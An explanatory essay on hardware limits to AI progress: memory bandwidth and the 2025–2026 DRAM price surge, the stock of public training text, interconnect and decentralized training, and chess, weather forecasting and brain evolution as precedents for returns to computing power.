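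William Wulf and Sally McKee coined the term "memory wall" for this problem in 1995. A processor keeps some data in a small, fast cache on the chip. If it finds 80% of what it needs there and fetches the other 20% from DRAM, it makes one fetch for every five steps. When a fetch takes longer than five steps, the fetches limit the processor's speed, and faster arithmetic does not increase it.

Whether memory bandwidth limits a program's speed depends on the program's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it does per byte it reads from memory. Nvidia's H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and read about 3.35 × 10¹² bytes a second, or roughly 300 operations per byte. Any calculation with a lower intensity leaves some of the chip's arithmetic units idle.

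The gap may have stopped widening recently. Nvidia's newer B200 has a little over twice both the 16-bit speed and the memory bandwidth of the H100. The faster growth of Epoch AI's index for running agents, which also counts memory and links, suggests the same. But the gap is still large, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, written in August 2026, still treats memory as the main constraint. It adds that reading from DRAM takes about a hundred times as much energy as reading from on-chip memory.

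### Generating one token

Consider a model with 35 billion weights of two bytes each, or 70 gigabytes, running on one H100 with 80 gigabytes of HBM. A language model writes one token at a time, and to produce each one the chip must use every weight. (Some models use only part of their weights for each token, but this one uses them all.)

1. The chip reads 70 gigabytes at 3,350 gigabytes a second, which takes 21 milliseconds.
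2. It does one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 70 billion operations. At peak speed these take 0.07 milliseconds.
3. The chip can read and calculate at the same time, so the slower job decides the total. One user gets about 48 tokens a second, and the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

Doubling the chip's memory bandwidth would raise output from 48 to 96 tokens a second, while doubling its arithmetic speed would leave output at 48. For a single user, output speed therefore rises roughly in proportion to bandwidth and hardly depends on FLOP/s.

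Gholami and colleagues measured the effect on an Intel processor. They compared GPT-2, which writes token by token, with BERT-Base, a model of nearly the same size that processes a whole text at once. The two needed similar numbers of operations, but GPT-2 took much longer because it kept rereading its weights. Both models are small and old, and each served one request at a time. The researchers acknowledge that large batches behave differently.

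Batching is the main way around the memory bandwidth limit. If 300 people use the model above at once, the chip can read each weight once and apply it to all 300 conversations. The arithmetic then takes as long as the reading, and total output approaches 14,000 tokens a second on the same hardware.

The obstacle is memory capacity, because the system keeps a key-value cache for every conversation. The cache stores intermediate results for each earlier token so that the system doesn't have to recompute them. If the cache takes 200 kilobytes per token, the 10 gigabytes left over on the H100 hold 50,000 tokens, enough for one long document or for 300 conversations of under 170 tokens each. Nvidia's Rubin chip carries up to 288 gigabytes of HBM4 (Sharma, 2026, *How AI boom is exhausting memory supply, sending RAM prices soaring*), which would give the same 300 users about 3,600 tokens each. Agents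 that work for hours accumulate far longer histories, which is why AI companies want so much memory per chip.

Developers can also store the weights in fewer bits. Gholami and colleagues report that using 4-bit weights reduces accuracy only slightly. In the example, it would cut the reading time from 21 milliseconds to about 5. Going below four bits is much harder, so this gain is largely unrepeatable. Developers can also split the model over eight chips so that each reads an eighth of it, provided that the links between the chips are fast enough.

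Training suffers less from slow memory because the chip applies each weight to thousands of tokens at a time. Memory capacity is more often the constraint. Discarding intermediate results and recomputing them when needed can cut memory use by up to a factor of five, for about 20% more arithmetic. Training compute has already passed the limit that Asterisk derived from memory speeds.

### The reversal of 2025 and 2026

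The market research firm Counterpoint estimated that worldwide DRAM revenue reached nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 369% more than a year earlier, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. Another research firm, TrendForce, estimated $192.6 billion, according to the Taiwanese news report *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* from 聯合新聞網.

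Most of the increase in DRAM revenue came from higher prices. Counterpoint says shipments rose only about 4%, which IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元，同比大增 369% 实现超级周期* (2026) specifies is growth over the previous quarter. Some reports set this figure beside the 369% year-on-year rise in revenue as if both covered a year.

In late October Counterpoint put the price of DRAM at about $2 per gigabit, or $16 per gigabyte, up from an earlier 20 to 30 cents per gigabit. It didn't date the earlier price, but that price must be from more than a year before. In the third quarter of 2026 the average price was $1.90 per gigabit, and revenue was up 369% from a year earlier. If shipments had not fallen over that year, the price in the third quarter of 2025 was at least 41 cents. J.P. Morgan estimated in August that memory prices had risen more than 400% since the start of 2024, according to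 TechSpot.

A rise from 20–30 cents to $2 is a seven- to tenfold increase. At the 15% annual decline that AI Impacts found after 2010, prices would take 12 to 14 years to fall back.

Prices rose fastest in the winter. Contract prices for conventional DRAM (everything except HBM) rose 45–50% in the last quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce figures in Evertiq (2026). EMSNow's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* reports that TrendForce forecast a further rise of 90–95% for the next quarter. Together, the two increases would nearly triple the price in six months.

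Flash prices rose almost as steeply. According to Counterpoint figures cited in Multiplayer.it's *Memorie NAND, ricavi quintuplicati in un anno*, flash revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly 400% higher than a year earlier, while the number of bits shipped grew 14%, so the average price per bit more than quadrupled. Consumer drive prices had already risen sharply by March, when Tom's Hardware found both SSDs and hard disks more expensive than ever. Hard disks have no industry-wide price figure comparable to those for DRAM and flash.

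| Product | Earlier price | Later price | Factor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM, per gigabit | $0.20–0.30 (undated) | about $2 (October 2026) | 7–10 | TechRadar |
| One 16-gigabit DDR5 chip | $8.70 (October 2025) | $48 (September 2026) | 5.5 | TechRadar |
| Flash, average per bit | third quarter of 2025 | third quarter of 2026 | about 4.4 | Multiplayer.it |
| Samsung 1-terabyte SSD | $64 (August 2025) | $144 (March 2026) | 2.3 | Tom's Hardware |

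DDR5 is the current memory standard for PCs and servers. The $64 SSD price was unusually low, so that row probably exaggerates the rise.

AI chips are becoming more expensive to build as a result. Counterpoint expects the price of HBM4 to approach $4 per gigabit. At that price, the 288 gigabytes on one Rubin chip would cost about $9,200.

### Why high-bandwidth memory displaces ordinary memory

HBM and ordinary DRAM come from the same factories. Micron, one of the three big producers, stacks 12 to 16 layers into each unit of HBM. The layers need vertical connections, which take up silicon, and one faulty layer can spoil a whole stack. If each layer had a 99% chance of being sound, 15% of 16-layer stacks would fail. Sharma reports that making one bit of HBM therefore uses the capacity for about three bits of ordinary DRAM. A producer that moves a tenth of its capacity to HBM makes 10% less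 ordinary DRAM and gains HBM equal to only about 3% of its former output.

This displacement can't be the whole explanation, though. HBM revenue nearly doubled, but HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell in the third quarter of 2026 because revenue from ordinary memory grew faster. Counterpoint attributes this largely to AI agents, which run code, search files and use other software on conventional processors. Data centres now install one such processor for every two GPUs, up from one for every four, according to Counterpoint figures reported by IT之家. Each of these processors in Nvidia's newest racks comes with 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation.

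Conventional DRAM had higher margins than HBM by the last quarter of 2025, according to GamesBeat's *Memory chip prices soar up to 90% in Q1 2026* (2026). This gives producers a reason to move capacity back to conventional DRAM unless buyers pay more for HBM. Counterpoint reports that HBM prices are now catching up.

TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* (2026) found that memory suppliers were prioritizing servers over PCs and phones, and that buyers were switching to smaller memory modules to save money. Global smartphone shipments fell 20% over the year to the third quarter, and PC shipments fell by about as much.

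### How long the shortage could last

SK hynix, the second-largest producer, expects the shortage to persist through 2030. Micron thinks supply will be tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, and its new factory in Idaho won't produce wafers until mid-2027. Peter Shu, the chairman of Transcend, which makes memory modules and drives, instead expects prices to level off, with little room to rise further and little chance of falling. Willy Shih, a professor at Harvard Business School, notes that memory booms have always ended when new supply arrived, and he expects that supply in late 2027 or 2028. Shih has the best historical evidence. As TechRadar, which collected these views, points out, the producers have an interest in persuading customers to sign long contracts now.

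Forecasts disagree even about the next few months. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30 to 50% for two to three quarters. But TrendForce expects the number of bits shipped to keep growing in the last quarter of 2026. If TrendForce is even roughly right, a cut of that size can hardly apply to total output. It may apply only to the supply left for buyers without long-term contracts.

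Memory price forecasts need wide margins of error. For the last quarter of 2025, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised the expected price increase from 8–13% to 18–23%, and the actual increase was at least twice the revised forecast. Counterpoint Research's *Micron Achieves Record Performance Amid Surging Memory Prices* (2025) predicted a rise of 20% or more for the first quarter of 2026, but by February Counterpoint had measured 80–90%. Both firms now expect prices to rise more slowly. TrendForce forecasts increases of 10–15% for conventional DRAM and 15–20% for flash in the last quarter of 2026, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *AI Server Growth Demand Supports Q4 Memory Contract Price Uptrend*.

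Earlier shortages are an imperfect guide to this one. Floods in Thailand in 2011 closed disk factories and affected Backblaze's costs into 2013, but that shortage ended once production recovered. This time the factories are running but can't meet demand, so easing the shortage requires new factories, weaker demand or AI systems that need less memory.

Contracts could also delay any fall in memory prices. Micron has signed 26 multi-year agreements under which customers must pay whether or not they take the memory, and it expects them to cover more than 35% of its revenue through 2030. TrendForce estimates in 聯合新聞網 that long-term agreements cap the price of nearly half of DRAM purchases, which gives the largest buyers some protection against further rises. If AI spending weakened, customers bound by Micron's agreements would still have to pay for memory they no longer needed, and prices would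 fall only slowly for everyone else.

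## Broadband, training data and links between chips

AI companies use the internet to collect training text and send their models' answers to users, while cables inside data centres carry results between chips. Home broadband has sped up for decades with little direct effect on what AI can do. The links between chips matter far more because they limit how many chips can usefully train one model.

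### Home connections and traffic

In 1998 Jakob Nielsen, of the consultancy Nielsen Norman Group, proposed that a high-end user's connection speed grows by 50% a year. His record starts with a 1984 modem that carried 300 bits a second. CircleID's *Nielsen's Law of Internet Bandwidth* (2019) reports that he measured growth of 53% a year up to 1998 and 49% over the next decade, and that the rule still held in 2019. At 50% a year, speed doubles every 1.7 years, which matches the doubling time Epoch AI recently estimated for the performance per dollar of AI chips. The fastest services on sale may have improved faster, at closer to 60% a year according to Knittle's *Keeping Pace with Nielsen's Law* (2016).

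Typical users have seen much slower growth. Cisco's *Summertime and the viewin is easy depending on your broadband connection* gave an average fixed speed of 24.7 megabits a second in 2015 and forecast 47.7 for 2020, which is 14% growth a year. In *RL Post-Training on Macs*, the AI company Pluralis puts the global median at roughly 100 megabits. That is about four times the 2015 average, or about 14% growth a year if the figure describes 2026. Very fast connections pull an average above the median, so the true growth is probably somewhat higher. Growth in the top tier may also slow. Telecompetitor covered a demand forecast that rejects the usual assumption that 50% growth will continue indefinitely.

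Traffic growth has slowed too. Traffic doubled every year in the early 1990s but grew 24% in 2016, according to figures collected in *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022). The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, reports in *Mobile broadband traffic is growing faster* (2025) that fixed networks carry 7.3 zettabytes a year (a zettabyte is 10²¹ bytes) and mobile networks carry 1.5. Since 2021, fixed traffic has grown by an average of 16% a year and mobile traffic by 19%.

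ITU (2026) estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet, up from 6.1 billion a year earlier. The share is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones. The median price of a basic mobile data plan fell to 1.2% of average income, but it is still 6.1% in the least developed countries.

These figures bear on how many people can use AI, but connection speed hardly affects how well a text model works for them. At four bytes per token, Nielsen's 1984 modem could have delivered about nine tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. The average mobile subscription in low-income countries uses 3.4 gigabytes a month, enough for 850 million tokens. Video needs far more data, but for text the obstacles are access and price.

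### The stock of public text

The internet's larger contribution to AI is the material people have put on it. Traffic is a poor measure of this supply, because most traffic is people watching and reading things that already exist. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Google's index covers about 250 billion pages with 7,000 bytes of plain text each, or 1.75 petabytes. Annual internet traffic is about five million times that amount.

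At four bytes per token, 1.75 petabytes is about 440 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues account for the uncertainty in each figure and estimate a median of 510 trillion. The table shows their estimates for several sources, with images and video converted into an equivalent amount of text.

| Source | Trillions of tokens | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages | 130 | 100–260 |
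| Indexed web | 510 | 130–2,100 |
| Whole web, including pages that search engines miss | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 |
| Images | 300 | none given |
| Video | 1,350 | none given |

Much of the web is junk, and filtering experiments suggest that developers can use 10 to 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without hurting performance. But they can also train on the same text several times, which is about as useful as having three to five times as much text. Multiplying the 510 trillion tokens by middle values of 20% and four gives about 400 trillion, which agrees with the paper's estimate of the effective stock.

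The largest training sets held around 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that pace they reach 400 trillion in just over four years, so the paper's median date for using up the stock is 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. Demand has kept to the trend so far. The trend implies 24 trillion tokens for 2025, and Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth on over 30 trillion, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*

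The exhaustion date depends little on the size of the stock, which is the hardest number to estimate. Doubling the stock would delay exhaustion by nine or ten months, and using the whole web instead of the indexed part would delay it by about two years. New writing won't delay it much either, since the paper projects that the stock will grow by at most 10% a year.

Running out in this sense means that developers can't keep enlarging training sets with new human text, but they have several other options. In experiments that Villalobos and colleagues cite, repeating text and adding computer code made up for losing up to 75% of the available text. Developers can also use models to generate training text. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as running a model, so using one model to generate all the text for another of the same size raises the total arithmetic by only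 about a third, not counting text the developer discards.

Synthetic data thus makes up for a shortage of text by using more compute, which has been growing much faster than the web. But model-written text repeats the model's mistakes unless an independent check, such as running generated code against tests, filters them out. In 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that scaling would stall for lack of data at 10%. He has a commercial interest in the answer, but the arithmetic above also makes a complete halt look unlikely. It is more plausible that models would learn less from each unit of compute.

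### Why chips have to exchange results

Chips that train one model together have to coordinate every change to its weights. In the simplest arrangement, each server holds a full copy of the model and repeats four steps.

1. The developer divides a batch of text, often about 4 million tokens, among the servers.
2. Each server calculates how every weight should change to reduce the error on its own share. This list of changes is the gradient.
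3. The servers average their gradients over the network. Each has to receive about two numbers per weight, one while adding up the gradients and one while sharing the result.
4. Every server applies the average, so that all copies are identical when the next batch starts.

Adding servers shrinks each server's share of the training text, but the gradient stays the same size because it has one number for every weight. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) lists the speeds of Nvidia's DGX H100, a server with eight H100 chips. The server can receive 400 gigabytes a second from other servers, or 50 per chip, while each chip reads its own memory at 3,350 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's faster SuperPOD network raises the rate between servers from 400 to 1,800 gigabytes a second.

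The model in the memory example has 35 billion weights. With two-byte numbers, each server has to receive 140 gigabytes per batch, which takes 0.35 seconds on the ordinary network. The table assumes that the chips calculate at peak speed and exchange data at the same time, so each batch takes as long as the slower of the two.

| Servers | Chips | Arithmetic per batch | Exchange per batch | Training speed |
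|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 600 | 1.41 s | 0.35 s | 1 |
| 150 | 1,200 | 0.71 s | 0.35 s | 2 |
| 300 | 2,400 | 0.35 s | 0.35 s | 4 |
| 600 | 4,800 | 0.18 s | 0.35 s | 4 |

Up to 300 servers, doubling the hardware doubles the speed. The next doubling adds nothing.

A developer can postpone this point with larger batches, which give each server more arithmetic per exchange. But a batch is only a sample of text, and once the sample is large enough to show which way the weights should move, more text adds little. A standard approximation for the progress from one step is

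ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + b₀/b)

where ΔL is the reduction in error, b the batch size and b₀ a constant that depends on how noisy the gradients are. At b = b₀ a step achieves half the maximum progress. Doubling the batch then raises this to two thirds, so twice the arithmetic buys a third more progress per step. The constant rises as the model improves, so later stages of training can use larger batches.

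Developers can also divide the model itself, either by giving different layers to different chips or by splitting the large multiplications within a layer. Each method adds traffic between chips, and combining several works better than pushing one to its limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that when link speed is the bottleneck, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve typically falls with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. Doubling the number of chips then gives 1.6 to 1.7 times the useful work, an elasticity of 0.67 to 0.75.

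Even fairly small clusters can fall well short of peak speed. Ciccone (2025), who is preparing a training run across several European computing centres, reports 33% of peak at one of them, near the bottom of the 30 to 75% range in Asterisk's essay. That cluster had about 400 GPUs, judging by its speed of 1.4 million tokens a second in total and 3,500 per GPU. It was far too small for the limits above to explain a loss of two thirds, so most of the loss probably came from other causes, such as slow memory.

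### The largest efficient training run

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated how these losses grow with the size of a training run. For each size, they searched for the smallest cluster that could finish in three months and the fastest way to divide the work. With H100s, efficiency fell below 80% of a single chip's when runs reached about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. For sparse models, which use only part of their weights for each token, this threshold was 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The older A100's threshold on ordinary models was 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, slightly higher than the H100's, because its links are faster relative to its arithmetic. If training runs kept growing at the rate they were when the paper appeared in late 2024, they would reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP about three years later.

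Runs beyond that point are possible, but they waste more of the hardware. The absolute limit comes from latency, the delay before a result arrives regardless of the link's bandwidth.

1. A model with 100 blocks of layers needs 400 multiplications of large matrices in strict order for each batch. Each takes at least 9 microseconds, so a batch takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.
2. Three months leave time for about 2.2 billion batches. At 4 million tokens each, that is 9 quadrillion tokens.
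3. With the common recipe of 20 tokens per weight, the model can have 440 trillion weights, and training it takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Adding chips cannot overcome this limit, because the steps must run one after another. Other limits would probably stop a developer much earlier. Nine quadrillion tokens is over twenty times the effective stock of public text, and even a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost more than a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices. The efficiency limit matters more because it is close to the 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP at which Villalobos and colleagues expect a model to need all the usable text.

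The efficiency and latency limits are both rough, because they vary with the square of several uncertain quantities. For example, a nine-month run could be nine times as large as a three-month one. The assumption about batch size matters even more. The baseline assumes that batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute, but measurements on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek suggest something closer to the cube root, which would raise the H100's efficiency limit to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this "rather optimistic". They also assume that chips never fail, which makes all their results too favourable.

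Better hardware helps most when several parts improve together. Cutting every delay tenfold would raise the efficiency limit for ordinary models to 10²⁹ FLOP, and making the links between all chips as fast as those inside one server would raise it to 4 × 10²⁹. Doing both would raise it to 5 × 10³¹.

### Training across sites and over the internet

Ordinary training is impractical over home broadband. At 100 megabits a second, transferring the 140 gigabytes in the example above takes over three hours per batch. Training on 700 billion tokens, or 20 per weight, would require 175,000 batches, and the transfers alone would take about 62 years.

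DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), a method from Google DeepMind, makes the exchanges much less frequent. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many batches, and then the sites average the total changes to their weights. Ciccone tested 100 batches between exchanges, with the numbers compressed to as few as 4 bits. Together, these changes cut the time in the example from 62 years to 57 days. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so waiting too long makes the averaging less useful. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, exchanges one part of the model at a time while training continues, so the chips need not wait for the network at all if the exchanges are far enough apart.

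Researchers have since applied the idea to larger models. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 418*, a newsletter on AI research, describes DiLoCoX, a system that trained a model with 107 billion weights over links of one gigabit a second. In April 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) presented Decoupled DiLoCo, in which sites no longer wait for one another and can use different generations of chip. The company says the system trained more than 20 times as fast as conventional synchronisation. Vucense (2026) reports that the test used a model with 12 billion weights, four American regions and links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. The speed comparison seems to be with ordinary training over similarly slow links, so it doesn't show that scattered sites can match a single data centre.

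Covenant-72B is one of the largest models that volunteers have trained over the open internet. It has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (Clark 2026, *ImportAI 449*). At six operations per weight per token, its training took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is a fortieth of GPT-4's total and less than a 200th of the largest runs of 2025. Epoch AI's earlier *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* found that the largest models trained over the internet used 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Many proposals for regulating AI rely on that gap staying wide, because authorities can monitor a few large data centres more easily than thousands of small ones.

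Slow links are only part of the reason for the gap. Covenant had about 20 participants with eight B200 chips each, equivalent in total to about 350 H100s, while the largest data centre of mid-2025 had 300,000. Finding more participants is hard because each one's machine must hold the whole model. *Orion-100B*, a post by Macrocosmos, the developer of a rival model with 100 billion weights, puts the cost of taking part in Covenant at about $50 an hour. Pluralis aims to build models too large for any one participant's machine, and has trained one with 7.5 billion weights on more than 1,700 consumer GPUs.

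Large companies may also spread training over several sites because one site may not have enough electricity. Epoch AI studied a worst case for the network, a 10-gigawatt run that trains a model on 2,000 trillion tokens, five times the effective stock of public text. In practice, Epoch expects much of the compute to go into synthetic data and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from the results. The practice is easy to spread out because the machines doing it don't need to communicate with each other. In Pluralis' system, Macs download new weights and send back finished attempts. The weights take up 9 gigabytes, and a new version comes out roughly every ten minutes. Downloading them takes about twelve minutes at the median home speed, so an ordinary home connection is nearly fast enough to keep up.

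## Chess, weather forecasts and brains as precedents

Computers had been getting faster for half a century before large language models existed, so several older fields have long records of what the extra speed achieved. Chess programs and weather forecasts both suggest steeply diminishing returns to computing power. Human evolution seems to suggest otherwise, because human brains are only three or four times the size of apes' brains, yet humans are vastly more capable.

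### Five fields that used more computing power

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records of performance and computing power in five fields. Their chess programs date from 1957 to 2019. Ratings up to 2006 come from games against people, and later ones from the World Computer Chess Championship. They calculated each Go program's rating from its human opponents' rank and the handicap it received. For weather, they compared temperature forecasts by NOAA, the American weather agency, with the actual temperatures. They also studied predictions of protein folding and the oil company BP's success in drilling exploratory offshore wells. BP chooses where to drill by modelling how seismic waves reflect off rock.

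In each field they fitted the line

performance = a + b log₁₀(computing power)

where b is the gain from ten times the computing power. The last column of the table gives R², the share of the variation in performance that the line accounts for.

| Field | Observations | Measure | Change per tenfold increase | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | Elo rating | +242 points | 88% |
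| Go | 104 | Elo rating | +246 points | 49% |
| Three-day weather forecasts | 22 | Average temperature error | −0.33 °F | 94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | Match to the true shape, from 0 to 100 | +6.7 points | 87% |
| Oil exploration | 33 | Share of wells that succeed | +43 percentage points | 85% |

The error in NOAA's three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017, while the agency's computing power grew by about 50% a year. At that rate, computing power increased tenfold in nearly six years, and over the same period the error fell by about a third of a degree. Forecasts for four to seven days ahead improved at almost the same rate.

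The straight line assumes logarithmic returns, so the researchers also fitted power laws, which gave exponents between 0.02 and 0.11. The exponents for chess and Go mean little because Elo has no true zero. Temperature error does, and its exponent implies that ten times the computing power cuts the three-day error by about 8%. This power law explains 92% of the variation, almost as much as the straight line, so the data don't show which form is right. They can't both hold indefinitely, because the straight line reaches zero error after about nine more tenfold increases in computing power.

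### Why each improvement costs more

A chess program looks ahead through possible sequences of moves and estimates who is winning in each position it reaches. One move by one player is a ply. If each player always has ten moves to choose from, looking four plies ahead means examining 10⁴ positions, and looking six plies ahead means examining 10⁶. With m moves to choose from and enough computing power to examine C positions, the program can look ahead

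d = log C / log m

plies. Depth is therefore logarithmic in hardware. For the rating to be logarithmic too, each extra ply has to add about the same number of points, which the arithmetic doesn't guarantee.

Go shows that this explanation is incomplete. After one move by each player, there are 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go. Ten times the computing power would therefore add only half as many plies to plain look-ahead in Go as in chess, yet Go programs gained as many Elo points as chess programs. Good programs skip most of the legal moves, and they can spend extra computing power on judging each position more carefully.

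A weather forecasting model divides the atmosphere into boxes. Halving their size in all three dimensions takes eight times the computing power, so ten times the computing power makes the boxes a little less than half as wide. Forecasters also run the model many times from slightly different starting conditions, because small differences can grow into large ones, and this can multiply the computing power needed by 50 to 100. The computing power needed for more detail rises much more slowly than that needed to look further ahead in chess, but more detail evidently reduces the error only a little.

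### What the fits cannot separate

The high percentages in the table are weaker evidence than they look, because computing power rose steadily. The calendar year alone accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of NOAA's computing power, 94% for BP and 88% for chess. Anything else that improved steadily over the same decades, such as weather satellites, would fit the improvement in forecasts almost as well.

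Thompson and colleagues argue that more computing power caused the gains, and they cite experiments in each field. NOAA, for example, can let a calculation that normally has to finish in one hour run for two and check whether the forecast improves before it asks for money for a faster computer. Organisations have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on such machines, presumably because they expected results. This is good evidence that more computing power helps, but it doesn't show that computing power produced all of the historical gains.

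Better algorithms probably produced some of the gain. According to one study the researchers cite, a modern chess program could have matched Kasparov on a single 1994 personal computer, whereas Deep Blue needed a supercomputer. The researchers acknowledge that their estimates include the changes in algorithms that programmers made to exploit faster machines. The 242-point figure therefore probably overstates the effect of hardware alone, though perhaps not by much, since Deep Blue's engineers expected 200 points from each tenfold increase in speed when they planned their machine. Controlled experiments, in which researchers vary the compute behind a single game-playing method, isolate the effect better.

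The protein and oil results deserve much less weight. The researchers went through about 200 papers on protein folding and found usable figures for computing power in only five cases, one of which is itself a rough estimate. In oil, they dropped two of BP's competitors for lack of data and a third because its data looked unreliable. In the BP estimate, each tenfold increase in computing power adds 43 percentage points to the success rate, while the exhaustion of easy sites subtracts 14 points a year. BP's computers became 200,000 times as fast between 1999 and 2020, which implies a gain of about 230 points and a loss of about 290. A success rate can only lie between 0 and 100%, so the regression probably couldn't separate the two effects.

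### Felten's argument and the Elo scale

In January 2018 Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, used chess to argue against an "intelligence explosion", in which machines that can design better machines improve at runaway speed. He first observed, in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, that almost nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially. In his next post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, he considered what exponential growth in computing achieves. For more than 30 years, computers and chess algorithms both improved exponentially, yet the best programs' Elo ratings rose in nearly a straight line.

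Felten considers it plausible that designing machines is like chess in this respect. If so, a machine's intelligence would grow at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. Over time T, it would grow roughly as T log T, which is barely faster than linear growth.

Some readers objected that Elo is itself a logarithmic scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The odds are a player's game score divided by the opponent's, with a draw worth half a point to each. Ten times the computing power adds 242 Elo points, which multiplies the odds by 10^(242/400), or about 4, so the odds grow roughly as C^0.6, where C is computing power. The table applies this to a program that starts out level with a fixed opponent.

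| Computing power | Elo lead | Odds | Share of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 242 | 4 | 80% |
| 100 | 484 | 16 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 726 | 65 | 98.5% |

The same games show logarithmic returns in Elo, a power law in odds, and a curve that flattens out in points scored. When computing power grows by 38% a year, as it did in chess, the odds grow exponentially, doubling about every three and a half years. But the elasticity is 0.6, so doubling the hardware multiplies the odds by only 1.5. The Deep Blue engineers' figure of 200 Elo points gives an elasticity of exactly 0.5.

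In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten accepts that a scale based on odds would predict results equally well. He prefers Elo because chess officials adopted it long before this debate, and because the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide. These are sensible reasons to describe players in Elo, but they don't show that machine design follows Elo rather than odds, and his conclusion depends on the choice. If a machine improved at a rate proportional to its intelligence to the power 0.6, its intelligence would grow roughly as T^2.5, which is much faster than his T log T but still slower than exponential.

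In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad relies on the five-field study to argue that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware. He notes that the number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but that few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent. He challenges his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that has grown exponentially.

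Odds in chess are one such measure. At an elasticity of 0.6, a 33 million-fold increase in hardware would multiply them by about 35,000, which is consistent with Thorstad's claim that returns are sub-linear. But he also says that with sub-linear returns, hardware would have to grow faster than exponentially for intelligence to grow exponentially. That is true if returns are logarithmic, but if they follow a power law with any positive elasticity, exponential growth in hardware is enough.

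Chess also has a ceiling, since nobody can do better than perfect play. If a program errs in 1% of positions and a game lasts 50 moves, it makes an error about once every two games. Felten estimates that it therefore plays half its games perfectly and draws those games against a perfect opponent. That gives it a score of at least 25% overall, which puts it no more than about 200 rating points behind. The computer scientist Ken Regan estimated that perfect play would rate about 3600, at a time when the best programs were rated 3400 to 3500. Near that ceiling, the elasticity falls towards zero on either scale.

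A ceiling can make the benefits of steady progress arrive suddenly, as Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4* explains. Suppose people make errors in 8% of cases, and each tenfold increase in hardware halves a machine's error rate. Improving the machine from 16% to 8% adds nothing, because people do the job equally well. The next tenfold increase prevents half of the errors people make, and the one after that prevents only another quarter. Value per decision therefore jumps soon after the machine overtakes people and then levels off. Felten acknowledges that the gain could be larger, because people may use a better system more often or find new tasks for it.

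### From ape brains to human brains

Evolution is the main precedent for high returns. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes the claim that linear gains in intelligence always need exponentially more hardware. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. Over some five million years, human ancestors became far more capable, while their brains grew by nowhere near a factor of a hundred.

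Yudkowsky also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about a fifth of the body's total. If a mutation let the brain do the same thinking with less tissue, and extra thinking brought little advantage, natural selection would favour smaller brains because they need less food. Human ancestors' brains grew instead, so the benefit of additional tissue must have continued to outweigh the energy it used as the brain's organisation improved. He admits that this gives no figure for the returns.

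Nobody can calculate an elasticity for brain size, because no accepted scale of ability with a true zero covers both apes and humans. Brain size also wasn't the only thing that changed. Yudkowsky himself credits most of the difference to better "algorithms", meaning the way the brain processes information. He reasons that organs can change size quickly under selection, so humans would have evolved much sooner if enlarging an ape's brain were enough. He concludes that the returns on hardware depend on the algorithms, and that nobody can use Moore's law alone to predict when AI will arrive.

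Some neuroscientists give size a larger role. According to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, human brains have about three times as many neurons as gorilla and orangutan brains, and research cited there describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* finds that the human brain follows the usual primate proportions and stands out only for its total number of neurons. It suggests that human ancestors overcame an energy limit that keeps other primates' brains small. If so, Yudkowsky's argument from timing is weaker, because limited food could have held back brain growth even if larger brains alone would have brought large gains.

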